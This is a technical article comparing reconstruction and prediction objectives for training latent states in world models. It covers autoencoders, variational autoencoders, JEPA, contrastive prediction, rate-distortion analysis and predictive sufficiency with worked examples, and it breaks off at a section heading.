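# Reconstruction and prediction as objectives for learning a latent world state: what each keeps and what each discards

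## Latent states and the two kinds of training objective

In machine learning, a latent state is a list of numbers into which a system compresses what it has observed. A video frame may hold a million pixel values, while its latent state may have a few hundred entries, or only four. Each entry gets its meaning during training, not beforehand, as the system is adjusted to minimize a measure of error called the training objective. The objective therefore strongly affects which facts about the world the latent state keeps and which it discards.

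Two kinds of objective are commonly used to train a latent state. A reconstruction objective penalises errors in reproducing the current observation from the latent state, while a prediction objective penalises errors in forecasting a later one. A model can be trained with either on a stream of observations alone, without human labels, and both are used in systems for robotics and video generation. The latent state keeps different information under each objective, and researchers disagree about which is better for an agent.

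### The parts of the system

An observation $x_t$ is whatever the system receives at time step $t$, such as a video frame. An encoder $E$ turns it into the latent state $z_t = E(x_t)$, though some encoders take the whole history up to time $t$ instead of a single observation. A decoder $D$ maps a latent state back to an observation. A predictor $F$ maps a latent state to a later one, often with the agent's action $a_t$ as a second input.

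"World model" is a looser term. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and several other things that are called world models. Here it means only a learned model that forecasts how the latent state or the observations will change, often given an action. An agent can use such a model to try out actions before taking them, or to practise in it instead of in the world, where practice is slow and can damage things.

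The system builds the latent state $z_t$ from its sensor data, whereas the state of the world changes by its own laws, and Zhu warns that the two need not match one to one. A single photograph of a car does not show its speed, so an encoder that gets only that photograph cannot put the speed into $z_t$, whatever the objective. This is the usual reason for giving the encoder a history of observations. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, also distinguishes a state from a mere compression. A zip file, for example, compresses a video well but is a very poor basis for predicting what happens next.

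### Why compress at all

One reason to use latent states, according to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), is that a sequence of compact latent states takes less computation to generate and search than a sequence of full frames. This matters when a robot has to choose its next move quickly. The survey also notes that a latent state may hold exactly what the objective needs but lack the geometry or physics that a person would use to judge whether a forecast is plausible.

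Most of an observation is detail. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) roughly estimate in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, whereas a label that picks one of 1,024 categories contains 10. A model that has to account for every pixel uses much of its capacity on that detail.

Compression also keeps some objectives from being trivial. If the latent state is as large as the observation, an encoder and decoder can reconstruct the input perfectly by copying it, without learning anything about its structure.

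### Measuring what a latent state keeps

To say that a latent state "keeps" the position of a ball, one needs a measure. The theoretical one is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(w;z)=\sum_{w,z} p(w,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(w\mid z)}{p(w)}$$

Let $w$ be the toss of a fair coin and $z$ a clear photograph of the result. Seeing the photograph raises the probability of the true outcome from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the photograph carries one bit of information about the toss. A photograph of some other coin leaves the ratio at 1 and carries zero bits. For continuous quantities, the sum over outcomes becomes an integral, which is typically intractable for real images, as *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022)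 notes.

If the encoder computes $z$ from $x$ alone, then $I(w;z) \le I(w;x)$ by the data processing inequality. The encoder can preserve or lose the information $x$ contains about the world, but it cannot add any.

Information can be present and still be of little use. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) illustrate this with a photograph of a lion in the savannah and a dump of the file's raw bytes. The dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could not interpret it in time to escape the lion.

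Their remedy is the linear probe. They freeze the network, take its internal vector $z$, and fit a linear model to predict one chosen feature from it. They liken the probe to a thermometer because it has no influence on the network's training. When the feature is a number, such as a position, the probe is $\hat{w} = Wz$, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong, while a probe on one of the last layers got 31% wrong. The last layers cannot hold more information about the label than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a linear model can use.

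A low probe score does not show that the information is gone, because a more powerful probe may still find it. When van den Oord and colleagues probed their speech model for which of 41 speech sounds a speaker was making, a linear probe was right 64.6% of the time and a probe with one hidden layer 72.5%, so the model had kept some information that the linear probe missed. Probes can also score well on an untrained network, so a sensible experiment probes a random encoder too before crediting training for a high score. In a network with random weights, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% through the layers.

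### Two questions that often run together

Debates about these objectives tend to set reconstruction against prediction in latent space, as if a designer had one switch to flip. There are two switches. One sets whether the target is the current observation or a later one. The other sets whether the loss compares observations with observations (pixels with pixels, say) or latent states with latent states. Every combination exists:

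| | Error in observation space | Error in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Target from the current observation | Plain, variational and masked autoencoders | JEPA for still images |
| Target from a later observation | Next-frame prediction | Contrastive prediction; JEPA for video and control |

*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) compares a latent-space predictor with a variational autoencoder on a small artificial system. As the noise increased, probe scores for the autoencoder fell to about zero while the predictor's stayed high. But the two models differed in more than whether they reconstructed observations, because the predictor was trained to forecast the next time step and the autoencoder was not. When the autoencoder was also trained to decode a forecast of the next observation, its score rose, but only to 10–20%. The lack of forecasting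 therefore explains only part of the gap.

#### Current observation, observation space

The plain autoencoder encodes a frame, decodes it and pays for the difference. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, give the standard loss, here for one frame:

$$\lVert x_t - D(E(x_t))\rVert^2$$

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, has an encoder that outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid x_t)$ over latent states in place of a single vector. Its loss adds a second term to the reconstruction error:

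$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x_t)}\big[-\log p(x_t\mid z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The term pulls the encoder's output towards a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every frame, and so penalises the encoder for including information specific to the current frame.

The masked autoencoder hides part of the image and reconstructs the hidden part. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide 75% of the patches, because neighbouring patches are so alike that a small gap is easy to fill without any grasp of the scene. With $m$ equal to 1 on hidden pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the loss is, up to averaging:

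$$\lVert m\odot\big(x_t - D(E((1-m)\odot x_t))\big)\rVert^2$$

He and colleagues speak of "predicting" the hidden pixels. This usage is common in the field but often causes confusion, because the hidden pixels belong to the same moment as the visible ones and the loss does not involve the future.

#### Later observation, observation space

Next-frame prediction keeps the decoder and changes the target:

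$$\lVert x_{t+1} - D(F(E(x_t),a_t))\rVert^2$$

Plain video has no recorded actions, so $a_t$ drops out. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, saw predicting video frames as a promising way to learn features, since a system that forecasts frames accurately has to represent, to some degree, what is in the scene and how it moves. They also encountered the best-known flaw of this approach, which is that squared error gives blurry frames. When several futures are possible, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which is blurry even when each possible frame is sharp.

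*Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* (Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov, 2015) cleanly isolates the effect of the target's timing. An encoder reads ten frames of moving digits into a latent state. From that state, one decoder reproduces the same ten frames and a second forecasts the next ten. Researchers can train with either decoder or both. Both errors are measured in pixels, so the two objectives differ only in whether the target frames are the ones the encoder read or the ones that follow.

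#### Later observation, latent space

Contrastive prediction turns forecasting into a multiple-choice test. The system gets the latent state of the true later observation mixed in with latent states of unrelated observations, and has to pick out the true one. In the version of van den Oord and colleagues, $c_t$ summarises the latent states so far, $W_k$ is a learned matrix for forecasts $k$ steps ahead, and the sum runs over all $N$ candidates:

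$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^{\top}W_k c_t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j^{\top}W_k c_t)}$$

If $\mathcal{L}_N$ is the average value of this loss, then $I(x_{t+k};c_t)\ge\log N-\mathcal{L}_N$, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the summary and the future. This bound cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 10 bits with 1,024 candidates.

JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, has no wrong answers to choose among. The predictor outputs a latent state, and the loss is its distance from the encoder's own output for the next observation. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) has a loss of this form for its latent world model; for a predictor that gets only the current latent state and action, it is:

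$$\lVert F(E(x_t),a_t)-E(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The encoder now appears on both sides, so the system produces its own target. An encoder that gives every frame the same vector reduces this loss to exactly zero. This failure is known as collapse, and all practical JEPA systems include some mechanism to prevent it. The multiple-choice loss does not reward a constant encoder, because the model cannot tell which candidate is correct when they are all identical.

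#### Current observation, latent space

The remaining combination gets the least attention in arguments about world models. In *I-JEPA*, the still-image system of *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the encoder gets one block of an image and the predictor forecasts the latent representations of other blocks in the same image:

$$\lVert F(E(x_t^{\text{context}}))-\bar{E}(x_t)^{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

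Here $\bar{E}$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, processes the whole image before the system selects the target blocks. The task is close to the masked autoencoder's. Only the space in which predictions are compared with targets differs, so these two methods test that question better than most pairs compared in the literature.

#### Which loss trains the encoder

A system can make predictions in latent space with an encoder that was not trained for prediction. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026), engineers build most video world models by training an autoencoder to reconstruct frames, freezing it, and then training a predictor on its latent states. In terms of what the latent state holds, these models belong with autoencoders.

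Training can also combine objectives. Scardecchia and Yang use the loss $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$, where $\lambda=0$ is reconstruction alone and $\lambda=1$ is a temporal objective alone, such as latent-space prediction. One of the temporal objectives they try, inverse dynamics, does not fit the grid because its target is the action that led from one latent state to the next.

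### A scene to calculate with

It is hard to tell from real video what an objective keeps, because nobody has a full list of what the video contains. Researchers therefore build artificial worlds whose contents they know. Scardecchia and Yang use a world with two numbers that change with the agent's actions and a hundred that are fresh noise at every step. Potapov and colleagues mix a four-number signal with an irrelevant four-number distractor, which is largely predictable because its correlation from one step to the next is 0.9.

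The calculations in later sections use a scene of the same type, in which a fixed camera films a rolling ball, a flickering screen and a swaying tree. The picture also has a faint watermark, which differs between recordings but never changes within one. A single number describes each feature at each moment. A feature's variance is how much it contributes to the variation in the picture, and its correlation is how closely its value in one frame tracks its value in the next.

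| Feature | Variance | Correlation with next frame | Information shared with next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 1 | 0.9 | 1.20 bits |
| Flickering screen | 4 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Swaying tree | 3 | 0.6 | 0.32 bits |
| Watermark | 0.01 | 1 | no upper limit |

The last column assumes that each feature follows a bell curve, so a correlation of $\rho$ gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits. For the ball, that is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.19$, or about 1.20 bits. The watermark's entry is idealised because a continuous number that repeats exactly shares unlimited information with its repetition, whereas any real camera would round the number and make the information finite.

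This example is designed to separate a feature's share of the variance from its predictability. The screen makes up half of the total variance and is pure noise from frame to frame, while the watermark makes up about 0.1% and is fully predictable within a recording.

There is also a lamp that a coin toss turns on or off at each step, and an agent can tell from its setting which of two buttons gives a reward. The lamp's current setting gives no information about its next setting, but one bit about which button the agent should choose.

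If the latent state is too small to hold all of this, we can test what each of the objectives above keeps by training one encoder with each objective, freezing the encoders, and probing each one for the ball, the screen, the tree, the watermark and the lamp.

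## What reconstruction keeps and what it drops

The plain autoencoder is easiest to analyse when its encoder and decoder are linear, because that case has an exact solution. Real autoencoders are rarely linear, but much of the debate about reconstruction starts from this case. We assume that each feature of the scene brightens its own pattern of pixels, with one pattern for the screen and another for the tree, and that no two patterns overlap.

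### Squared error favours variance

Subtract the average frame from every frame, so that $x$ has mean zero. Let the latent state hold a single number, $z=w^{\top}x$, where $w$ is a direction of length 1 in pixel space. The decoder draws that number back along the same direction, giving $\hat{x}=wz$. No other encoder does better with this decoder, because $wz$ is already the closest point to $x$ on that line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the average error is:

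$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-ww^{\top}x\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}(w^{\top}x)^2$$

The first term on the right is the total variance of the picture, which training cannot change. The second is the variance along $w$, so the only way to lower the error is to find a direction with more variance. If the model can keep $k$ numbers, the same argument shows that the best choice is the $k$ perpendicular directions with the most variance. Statisticians call these the principal components of the data, and Esser and colleagues trace their link with linear autoencoders to a result from 1989.

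The scene's total variance is 8.01. With a one-number latent state, the reconstruction error is 4.01 if the number encodes the screen and 7.01 if it encodes the ball, so minimizing the error favors the screen. A second number would encode the tree, a third the ball and a fourth the watermark. A linear probe for the ball would therefore have an $R^2$ of 0 on a two-number latent state.

This calculation uses neither time nor reward. The autoencoder would learn the same thing if the frames of the video were shuffled. The lamp's place in the order depends on how much of the picture it lights up, so a floodlight would come early and a small indicator light late, even if the agent could use either one to work out which button to press.

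### Bits instead of dimensions

One entry of a latent state can store a value coarsely or finely, so the number of entries is only a rough measure of capacity. Rate–distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, uses bits instead. For a feature that follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest average squared error achievable with $R$ bits is $\sigma^2 2^{-2R}$, so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter. The first bit about the screen lowers its error by 3, from 4 to 1, while the first bit about the ball lowers its error by only 0.75.

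The best plan is to put each small fraction of a bit wherever the remaining error is largest, because it saves most there. At first everything goes to the screen. Once the screen's error has fallen to 3, the tree starts to receive bits too, and the two errors fall together. If the bits run out when the errors have reached a level $\theta$, feature $i$ has received:

$$R_i=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right)$$

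A feature whose variance is at or below the threshold $\theta$ gets nothing at all.

| Feature | Variance | Bits at $\theta=1$ | Bits at $\theta=0.25$ | Bits at $\theta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering screen | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Swaying tree | 3 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 4.11 |
| Rolling ball | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Watermark | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8.01 | 1.79 | 4.79 | 11.76 |

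With 1.79 bits per frame, the latent state roughly records the screen and the tree but contains nothing about the ball. The watermark gets no bits until the other three features together use almost 12.

### The variational autoencoder's two terms

The variational autoencoder's loss contains this trade-off explicitly. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) treats the reconstruction error as distortion and the KL term as rate. The KL term deserves that name because its average over all frames is:

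$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the encoder's output averaged over frames. The term is never smaller than the information the latent state carries about the frame, and the two are equal when $q(z)$ matches $p(z)$.

Many versions multiply the rate by a weight $\beta$, which is 1 in Kingma and Welling's original. Suppose the decoder's output has Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. For one feature with remaining error $D$, the loss is then, up to a constant:

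$$\frac{D}{2s^2}+\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $D=\beta s^2$, so $\beta s^2$ is the threshold $\theta$. With $s^2=1$, a weight $\beta$ of 1 produces the first column of bits in the table, and a weight of 0.25 produces the second, where the latent state includes the ball. Raising the weight to 3 removes the tree, and raising it to 4 also removes the screen, leaving the latent state empty.

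Researchers call this posterior collapse, whether it affects one entry of the latent state or all of them. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same condition for linear models and points out that a larger $\beta$ and a noisier decoder have the same effect. In the solvable model of *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023), a feature disappears once $\beta$ exceeds its signal variance plus its noise variance, and recovery of the signal is best when $\beta$ equals the noise variance alone. The KL term is not the only cause of collapse, though. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a linear variational autoencoder at its best solution recovers the principal components, and that its loss adds no bad local optima to those of the underlying probability model.

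The total loss does not measure how much information the latent state holds, because a model can trade rate for distortion without changing the total. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* shows models with equal totals and visibly different reconstructions, and recommends that researchers report rate and distortion separately.

### The case against reconstruction

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that the features with the most variance in natural photographs are mostly not the most useful ones. They computed the principal components of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, and made two filtered versions of it. One kept only the leading components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and the other kept only the trailing components, which account for 20% (the two versions overlap slightly). They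 then trained the same type of classifier from scratch on each version. It reached 45% test accuracy on the leading components and 55% on the trailing ones.

An autoencoder also learns the trailing components last. When Balestriero and LeCun tracked the error during training, it fell first along the leading components and exponentially more slowly along the rest. This would explain why masked autoencoders were still improving as feature extractors after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

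In a further experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories. The two in each pair were identical, except that one was also trained to classify the image from its latent state. Their reconstruction errors were the same on both training and test images, but classification accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The latent state had room for the category in a usable form, but training on reconstruction alone did almost nothing to make the encoder include it.

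"Uninformative" is too strong for these results. The leading components gave 45% accuracy across 200 categories, where random guessing gives 0.5%, so they evidently contain considerable information about the category. The filtering experiment also measures what a classifier can extract from filtered images, which is only indirect evidence about what a trained encoder keeps. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification also depends on the images. By Balestriero and LeCun's linear measure, the two agreed well on images without a background, even when the latent state had only 20% as many entries as the image. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all made the agreement worse.

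Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, make this dependence precise for linear models of data with some useful components and some irrelevant ones. In the simplest version of their result, with unlimited data and unaltered inputs, reconstruction keeps exactly the useful components if the weakest of them has more variance than the strongest irrelevant one. Otherwise it fails, and more data does not help. They recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant components are weak, and methods that match latent states when those components are strong.

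Their experiments with deep networks are consistent with this advice. They corrupted ImageNet images by pixelation, noise and blur, and fitted linear probes. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average. DINO, which learns to give similar latent states to altered versions of the same image, lost 10.5%.

Nonlinear autoencoders can learn features that the principal components miss. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) analyses a model in which a linear autoencoder misses a hidden feature, but suitable nonlinear ones find it by using statistics beyond variance and correlation. The nonlinear autoencoders have higher reconstruction error but better classification accuracy, so choosing by reconstruction error would select the linear autoencoder, which misses the feature.

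### Why small objects vanish

A small object contributes little variance because it fills few pixels. If a white ball covers four of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 frame with a black background, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out the ball adds 4 to the squared error. Getting every other pixel wrong by about 3% of the brightness range adds the same amount. A model with limited capacity may therefore reduce its error more by reconstructing the background more accurately than by including the ball.

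Okada and Taniguchi (2020) called this "object vanishing" in *Dreaming*. They studied Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model partly by reconstruction and trains its policy inside that model. In a task that requires a simulated arm to reach a target, Dreamer scored 947 out of 1,000 on the easy version and 8 on the hard one, where the target is much smaller. Okada and Taniguchi's own agent, which has no decoder in its training loss, scored 905 on the easy version and 868 on the hard one.

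The agent without a decoder also needed random cropping of its training images, and scored only 11 on the small target without it. In some tasks the camera follows a running robot, so the agent has to judge its speed from the floor. The model without a decoder failed to retain the floor's checkered pattern, which Dreamer kept. Dreamer did better on three of the four locomotion tasks, scoring 955 against 469 on one of them.

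*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with a benchmark that shrinks the objects that matter in standard control tasks, in one case to a third of their original size. It too reports substantial gains from replacing the decoder, but without any cropping.

Whether a model drops an object also depends on the model's capacity and on what else is in the picture, as the threshold would suggest. *Drama* (2024) describes a small world model that often left the ball out of its imagined frames of the video game Breakout. A larger version restored the ball in most frames. The small version did not have this problem in Pong, which has a similar ball and paddle but lacks Breakout's wall of coloured bricks.

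### Changing what counts as error

The most direct remedy is to give some pixels more weight. If errors on the ball's pixels count five times as much, the ball's effective variance rises from 1 to 5 and exceeds the screen's. At a threshold of 1, the ball would get about 1.16 bits.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested an extra loss on the ball's pixels in five world models, some that reconstruct frames and some that forecast them. All five had visible faults, such as balls that disappeared or changed direction for no reason. They trained each model with and without the extra loss, froze it, and trained a new player entirely on the images it generated. For four of the models, the extra loss raised the player's average score in real Pong by 5.8 to 12 points, on a scale from −21 to 21. The player trained on the fifth stayed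 at −21, mainly because that model responded poorly to the player's actions.

This is good evidence that the pixel loss was part of the problem, since little else changed. The size of the benefit is less certain because each setting had only three training runs, the scores varied widely, and Lu and colleagues chose the weight for each model using the same kind of score that they report.

Weighting only works if someone knows which pixels matter. Lu and colleagues knew that the ball mattered. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses an existing controller to find the important pixels, so no one has to name objects. The method blanks out one image patch at a time, measures how much the controller's action changes, and gives more weight to the patches with the largest effect. This makes the reconstruction of the background worse, which is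 intentional.

A perceptual loss compares images by way of a second network $\phi$, which somebody has already trained for another purpose and which stays fixed:

$$\lVert \phi(x_t)-\phi(D(E(x_t)))\rVert^2$$

A feature now affects the loss only to the extent that it changes the output of $\phi$. If the flicker of the screen hardly affects that output, the autoencoder gains little by recording it. But if small balls don't affect the output either, extra capacity will not make the autoencoder record the ball. Enthusiasm for using this idea in world models exceeds the evidence for it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an automated research system that tried to replace Dreamer's pixel loss with a perceptual one, but the system failed to get the ordinary Dreamer working and never tested the replacement.

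### Noise and masking

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reproduce a clean frame from a corrupted one. Whether this changes what it keeps depends on the corruption. If the noise has variance $s^2$ in every direction, the best linear guess of a feature with variance $\sigma^2$ reduces the squared error by $\sigma^4/(\sigma^2+s^2)$. For $s^2=4$, the reduction is 2 for the screen, 1.29 for the tree and 0.2 for the ball, which is the same order as before. Balestriero and LeCun prove more generally that, in linear models, such noise does not change how well the latent state supports any later classification task.

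Noise added only to the irrelevant features can make them worth less than the relevant ones. Suppose training adds artificial flicker of variance $a$ to the screen alone. The screen is then worth $16/(4+a)$, which is less than the ball's 1 when $a$ exceeds 12. This is an instance of the condition Van Assel and colleagues derive, and it again requires someone to know which features are irrelevant.

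Masking needs less of that knowledge. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, compare what a linear autoencoder gains by keeping a direction $r$ with and without masking. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and $\rho$ the share of pixels that the mask hides:

$$\text{unmasked: } r^{\top}\Sigma r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\,r^{\top}(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,r$$

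The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains each pixel's own variance. It drops out under masking because a hidden pixel cannot help to predict itself. Take one pixel that flickers alone with variance 4, and two pixels with variance 0.5 each that always brighten together. Without masking, the lone pixel is worth 4 and the pair 1. With half the pixels hidden, the lone pixel is worth nothing and the pair 0.125. (The full masked loss also has a penalty for relying on noisy pixels.)

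Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that, for some patterns of unequal noise across pixels, a masked linear autoencoder recovers a feature that many pixels share, given enough images per pixel. Under the same conditions, an unmasked one fails at any fixed number of images per pixel. Drawing a fresh mask each time also helps. When the shared feature is weak and masks hide 75% of the pixels, their formula implies that training with one fixed mask per image takes about 2.7 times as many images as training with fresh masks.

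Masking does not solve the problem of the flickering screen, however. The screen's pixels flicker together, so encoding the flicker in the visible part still helps the model predict the hidden part. Masking discards noise that is independent between pixels, but the flicker is independent only between frames. Masking may even make the model less likely to encode a very small ball, because a mask that covers the whole ball leaves nothing to infer it from.

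The size of the mask matters too. Balestriero and LeCun found that the best size varied between datasets, and that most masks did harm for images of handwritten digits. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that hiding two-by-two blocks of patches instead of single patches raised a measure of ImageNet accuracy by 19 percentage points. Larger gaps are harder to fill by copying from neighbouring patches, but eight-by-eight blocks gave poor results because too little remained to predict them from.

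### What reconstruction has in its favour

With enough capacity, reconstruction keeps everything in $x$. If the decoder can recover $x$ exactly from $z$, then $z$ contains all the information that $x$ does about the ball, the watermark, the lamp and anything else in view. Any visible detail that a later task needs is therefore still in $z$.

Collapse also does not lower a plain autoencoder's loss. If the encoder is constant, the decoder can do no better than output the average frame, which gives the full error of 8.01. Any encoder that lets the decoder track some feature gives a lower error. Posterior collapse happens only because the variational autoencoder's loss also penalizes information in the latent.

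Reconstruction also has the practical benefit that people can look at the output. Lu and colleagues discovered the missing balls by watching generated frames. A good picture is weaker evidence of the latent state's quality than a bad one, since Balestriero and LeCun's paired autoencoders produced equally good pictures from latent states of very different quality.

Yang and colleagues add that pixels involve less human guesswork than other targets, because nobody has to decide in advance which features to emphasise or which changes to ignore. This is largely right, although squared error weights features in proportion to their variance, which is itself a guess about what matters. Their masked autoencoder, Pixio, which learned from two billion web images, is good evidence for the approach. With the encoder frozen, its typical error in estimating depth in indoor scenes was 0.268, against 0.320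 for DINOv3, a larger and more recent relative of DINO. On a set of robot-learning benchmarks, it averaged 78.4, against 75.3 for DINOv3.

Part of Pixio's improvement over earlier masked autoencoders came from a deeper decoder. Yang and colleagues suspect that a weak decoder forces the last layers of the encoder to reconstruct the image. Consistent with this, the most useful features in the original design were around layer 20 of the encoder's 32. Pixio is still less accurate than DINOv3 at classifying ImageNet photographs with a linear probe. That comparison is not quite fair, because ImageNet pictures made up about a tenth of DINOv3's training data, and Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any in Pixio's.

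## Predictive sufficiency: what a state must hold to forecast the future

Forecasting usually requires less information than reconstructing the current frame, because much of a frame doesn't help predict later ones. It can also require information that the current frame lacks, such as the direction in which things are moving. Statisticians defined what a forecast requires long before anyone trained a world model, and their definitions apply to any encoder, whatever its training objective.

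### Sufficiency

Let $x_{\le t}$ stand for all observations so far and $x_{>t}$ for all later ones, and suppose that the encoder computes $z_t$ from $x_{\le t}$. The latent state is predictively sufficient if, given $z_t$, the past adds nothing to the forecast:

$$P(x_{>t}\mid z_t,x_{\le t})=P(x_{>t}\mid z_t)$$

A state $z_t$ is sufficient if the past and the future are conditionally independent given $z_t$. It must predict the whole distribution of possible futures, not only the best single guess. For example, two weather patterns might lead to the same average rainfall, one through steady drizzle and the other through occasional floods. A state that merges them gives the right average but is not sufficient, because it loses the difference between their distributions.

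Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, defines sufficiency through mutual information instead, and shows that the two definitions agree. Because $z_t$ is a function of the past, the chain rule for information gives:

$$I(x_{\le t};x_{>t})=I(z_t;x_{>t})+I(x_{\le t};x_{>t}\mid z_t)$$

The last term is what the past still adds for someone who already has $z_t$. It is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, and then $z_t$ contains as much information about the future as the entire past does. (If the amounts are infinite, as for the idealised watermark, they can be equal even when the state has lost something, so conditional independence is the safer definition.)

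Shalizi also cites a classical result from decision theory that the best possible forecaster needs nothing beyond a sufficient state, whatever loss function scores the forecasts. But a low loss does not guarantee sufficiency, because some losses ignore part of the distribution. A network minimises squared error by predicting the correct average, which it can do with a state that merges the drizzle and the floods.

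### Minimality and causal states

The complete history is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require compression. A sufficient state is minimal if every other sufficient state determines it, which means it separates two histories only when every other sufficient state also separates them.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, construct such a state by grouping together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call these groups causal states, and the state is the label of the group.

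The label is sufficient because all pasts in a group give the same forecast, so knowing which of them occurred adds nothing. If any other sufficient state has the same value for two pasts, its forecast must match the forecast from each of them, so the two pasts have the same forecast and belong to the same group. That state's value therefore determines the group, which makes the label minimal.

"Predictive state" is a clearer term than "causal state", because the grouping uses only how often things follow one another, not what happens when someone intervenes. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, admit this but keep "causal state" as "less awkward than the others". Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, avoid the name and trace many independent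 inventions of essentially the same idea back to 1971.

The entropy of the predictive state is the amount of memory, in bits, that optimal forecasting requires. Shalizi proves that this entropy is never less than the information the past and the future share. The entropy can be greater when the future is partly random, since a state may have to store one bit to shift some later probability from 50% to 60%.

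Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, allow any forecast target, so reconstruction becomes the case where the target is the current observation. In that case the encoder can merge only identical observations, and the minimal state is the observation itself. A later target lets the encoder merge observations that look different but have the same consequences. This treatment of reconstruction applies only when reconstruction is exact, not to an autoencoder with too little capacity.

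### A ball on a ring of eight positions

A small example lets us count the bits. A ball moves around a ring of eight positions, one step per frame, in a direction set by a coin toss before the recording began. Each frame also shows five new random bits beside the ball.

The frame holds 8 bits, 3 for the position and 5 for the random display. From the second frame onwards, the history determines the direction, and everything predictable about the future depends on position and direction alone. The predictive state therefore holds 4 bits, 3 for the position and 1 for the direction. The frame contains the same 3 position bits, but it lacks the direction bit and includes 5 display bits that don't help predict the future.

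| What the latent state holds | Bits held | Bits about the next frame | Bits about the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame, copied perfectly | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Next position of the ball | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Position and direction | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Last two frames, copied perfectly | 14 | 3 | 4 |

A perfect copy of the current frame narrows the ball's next position from eight possibilities to two, which provides 2 of the 3 available bits. A larger latent state or a more accurate decoder would not help, because the frame does not contain the ball's direction. Giving the encoder two frames is not enough either if the decoder still has to reproduce only the latest one, because including the direction in the state does not lower the loss. Training the decoder to reproduce both frames makes the state include the direction, but the state then also has to hold ten random bits.

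### From the next frame to the whole future

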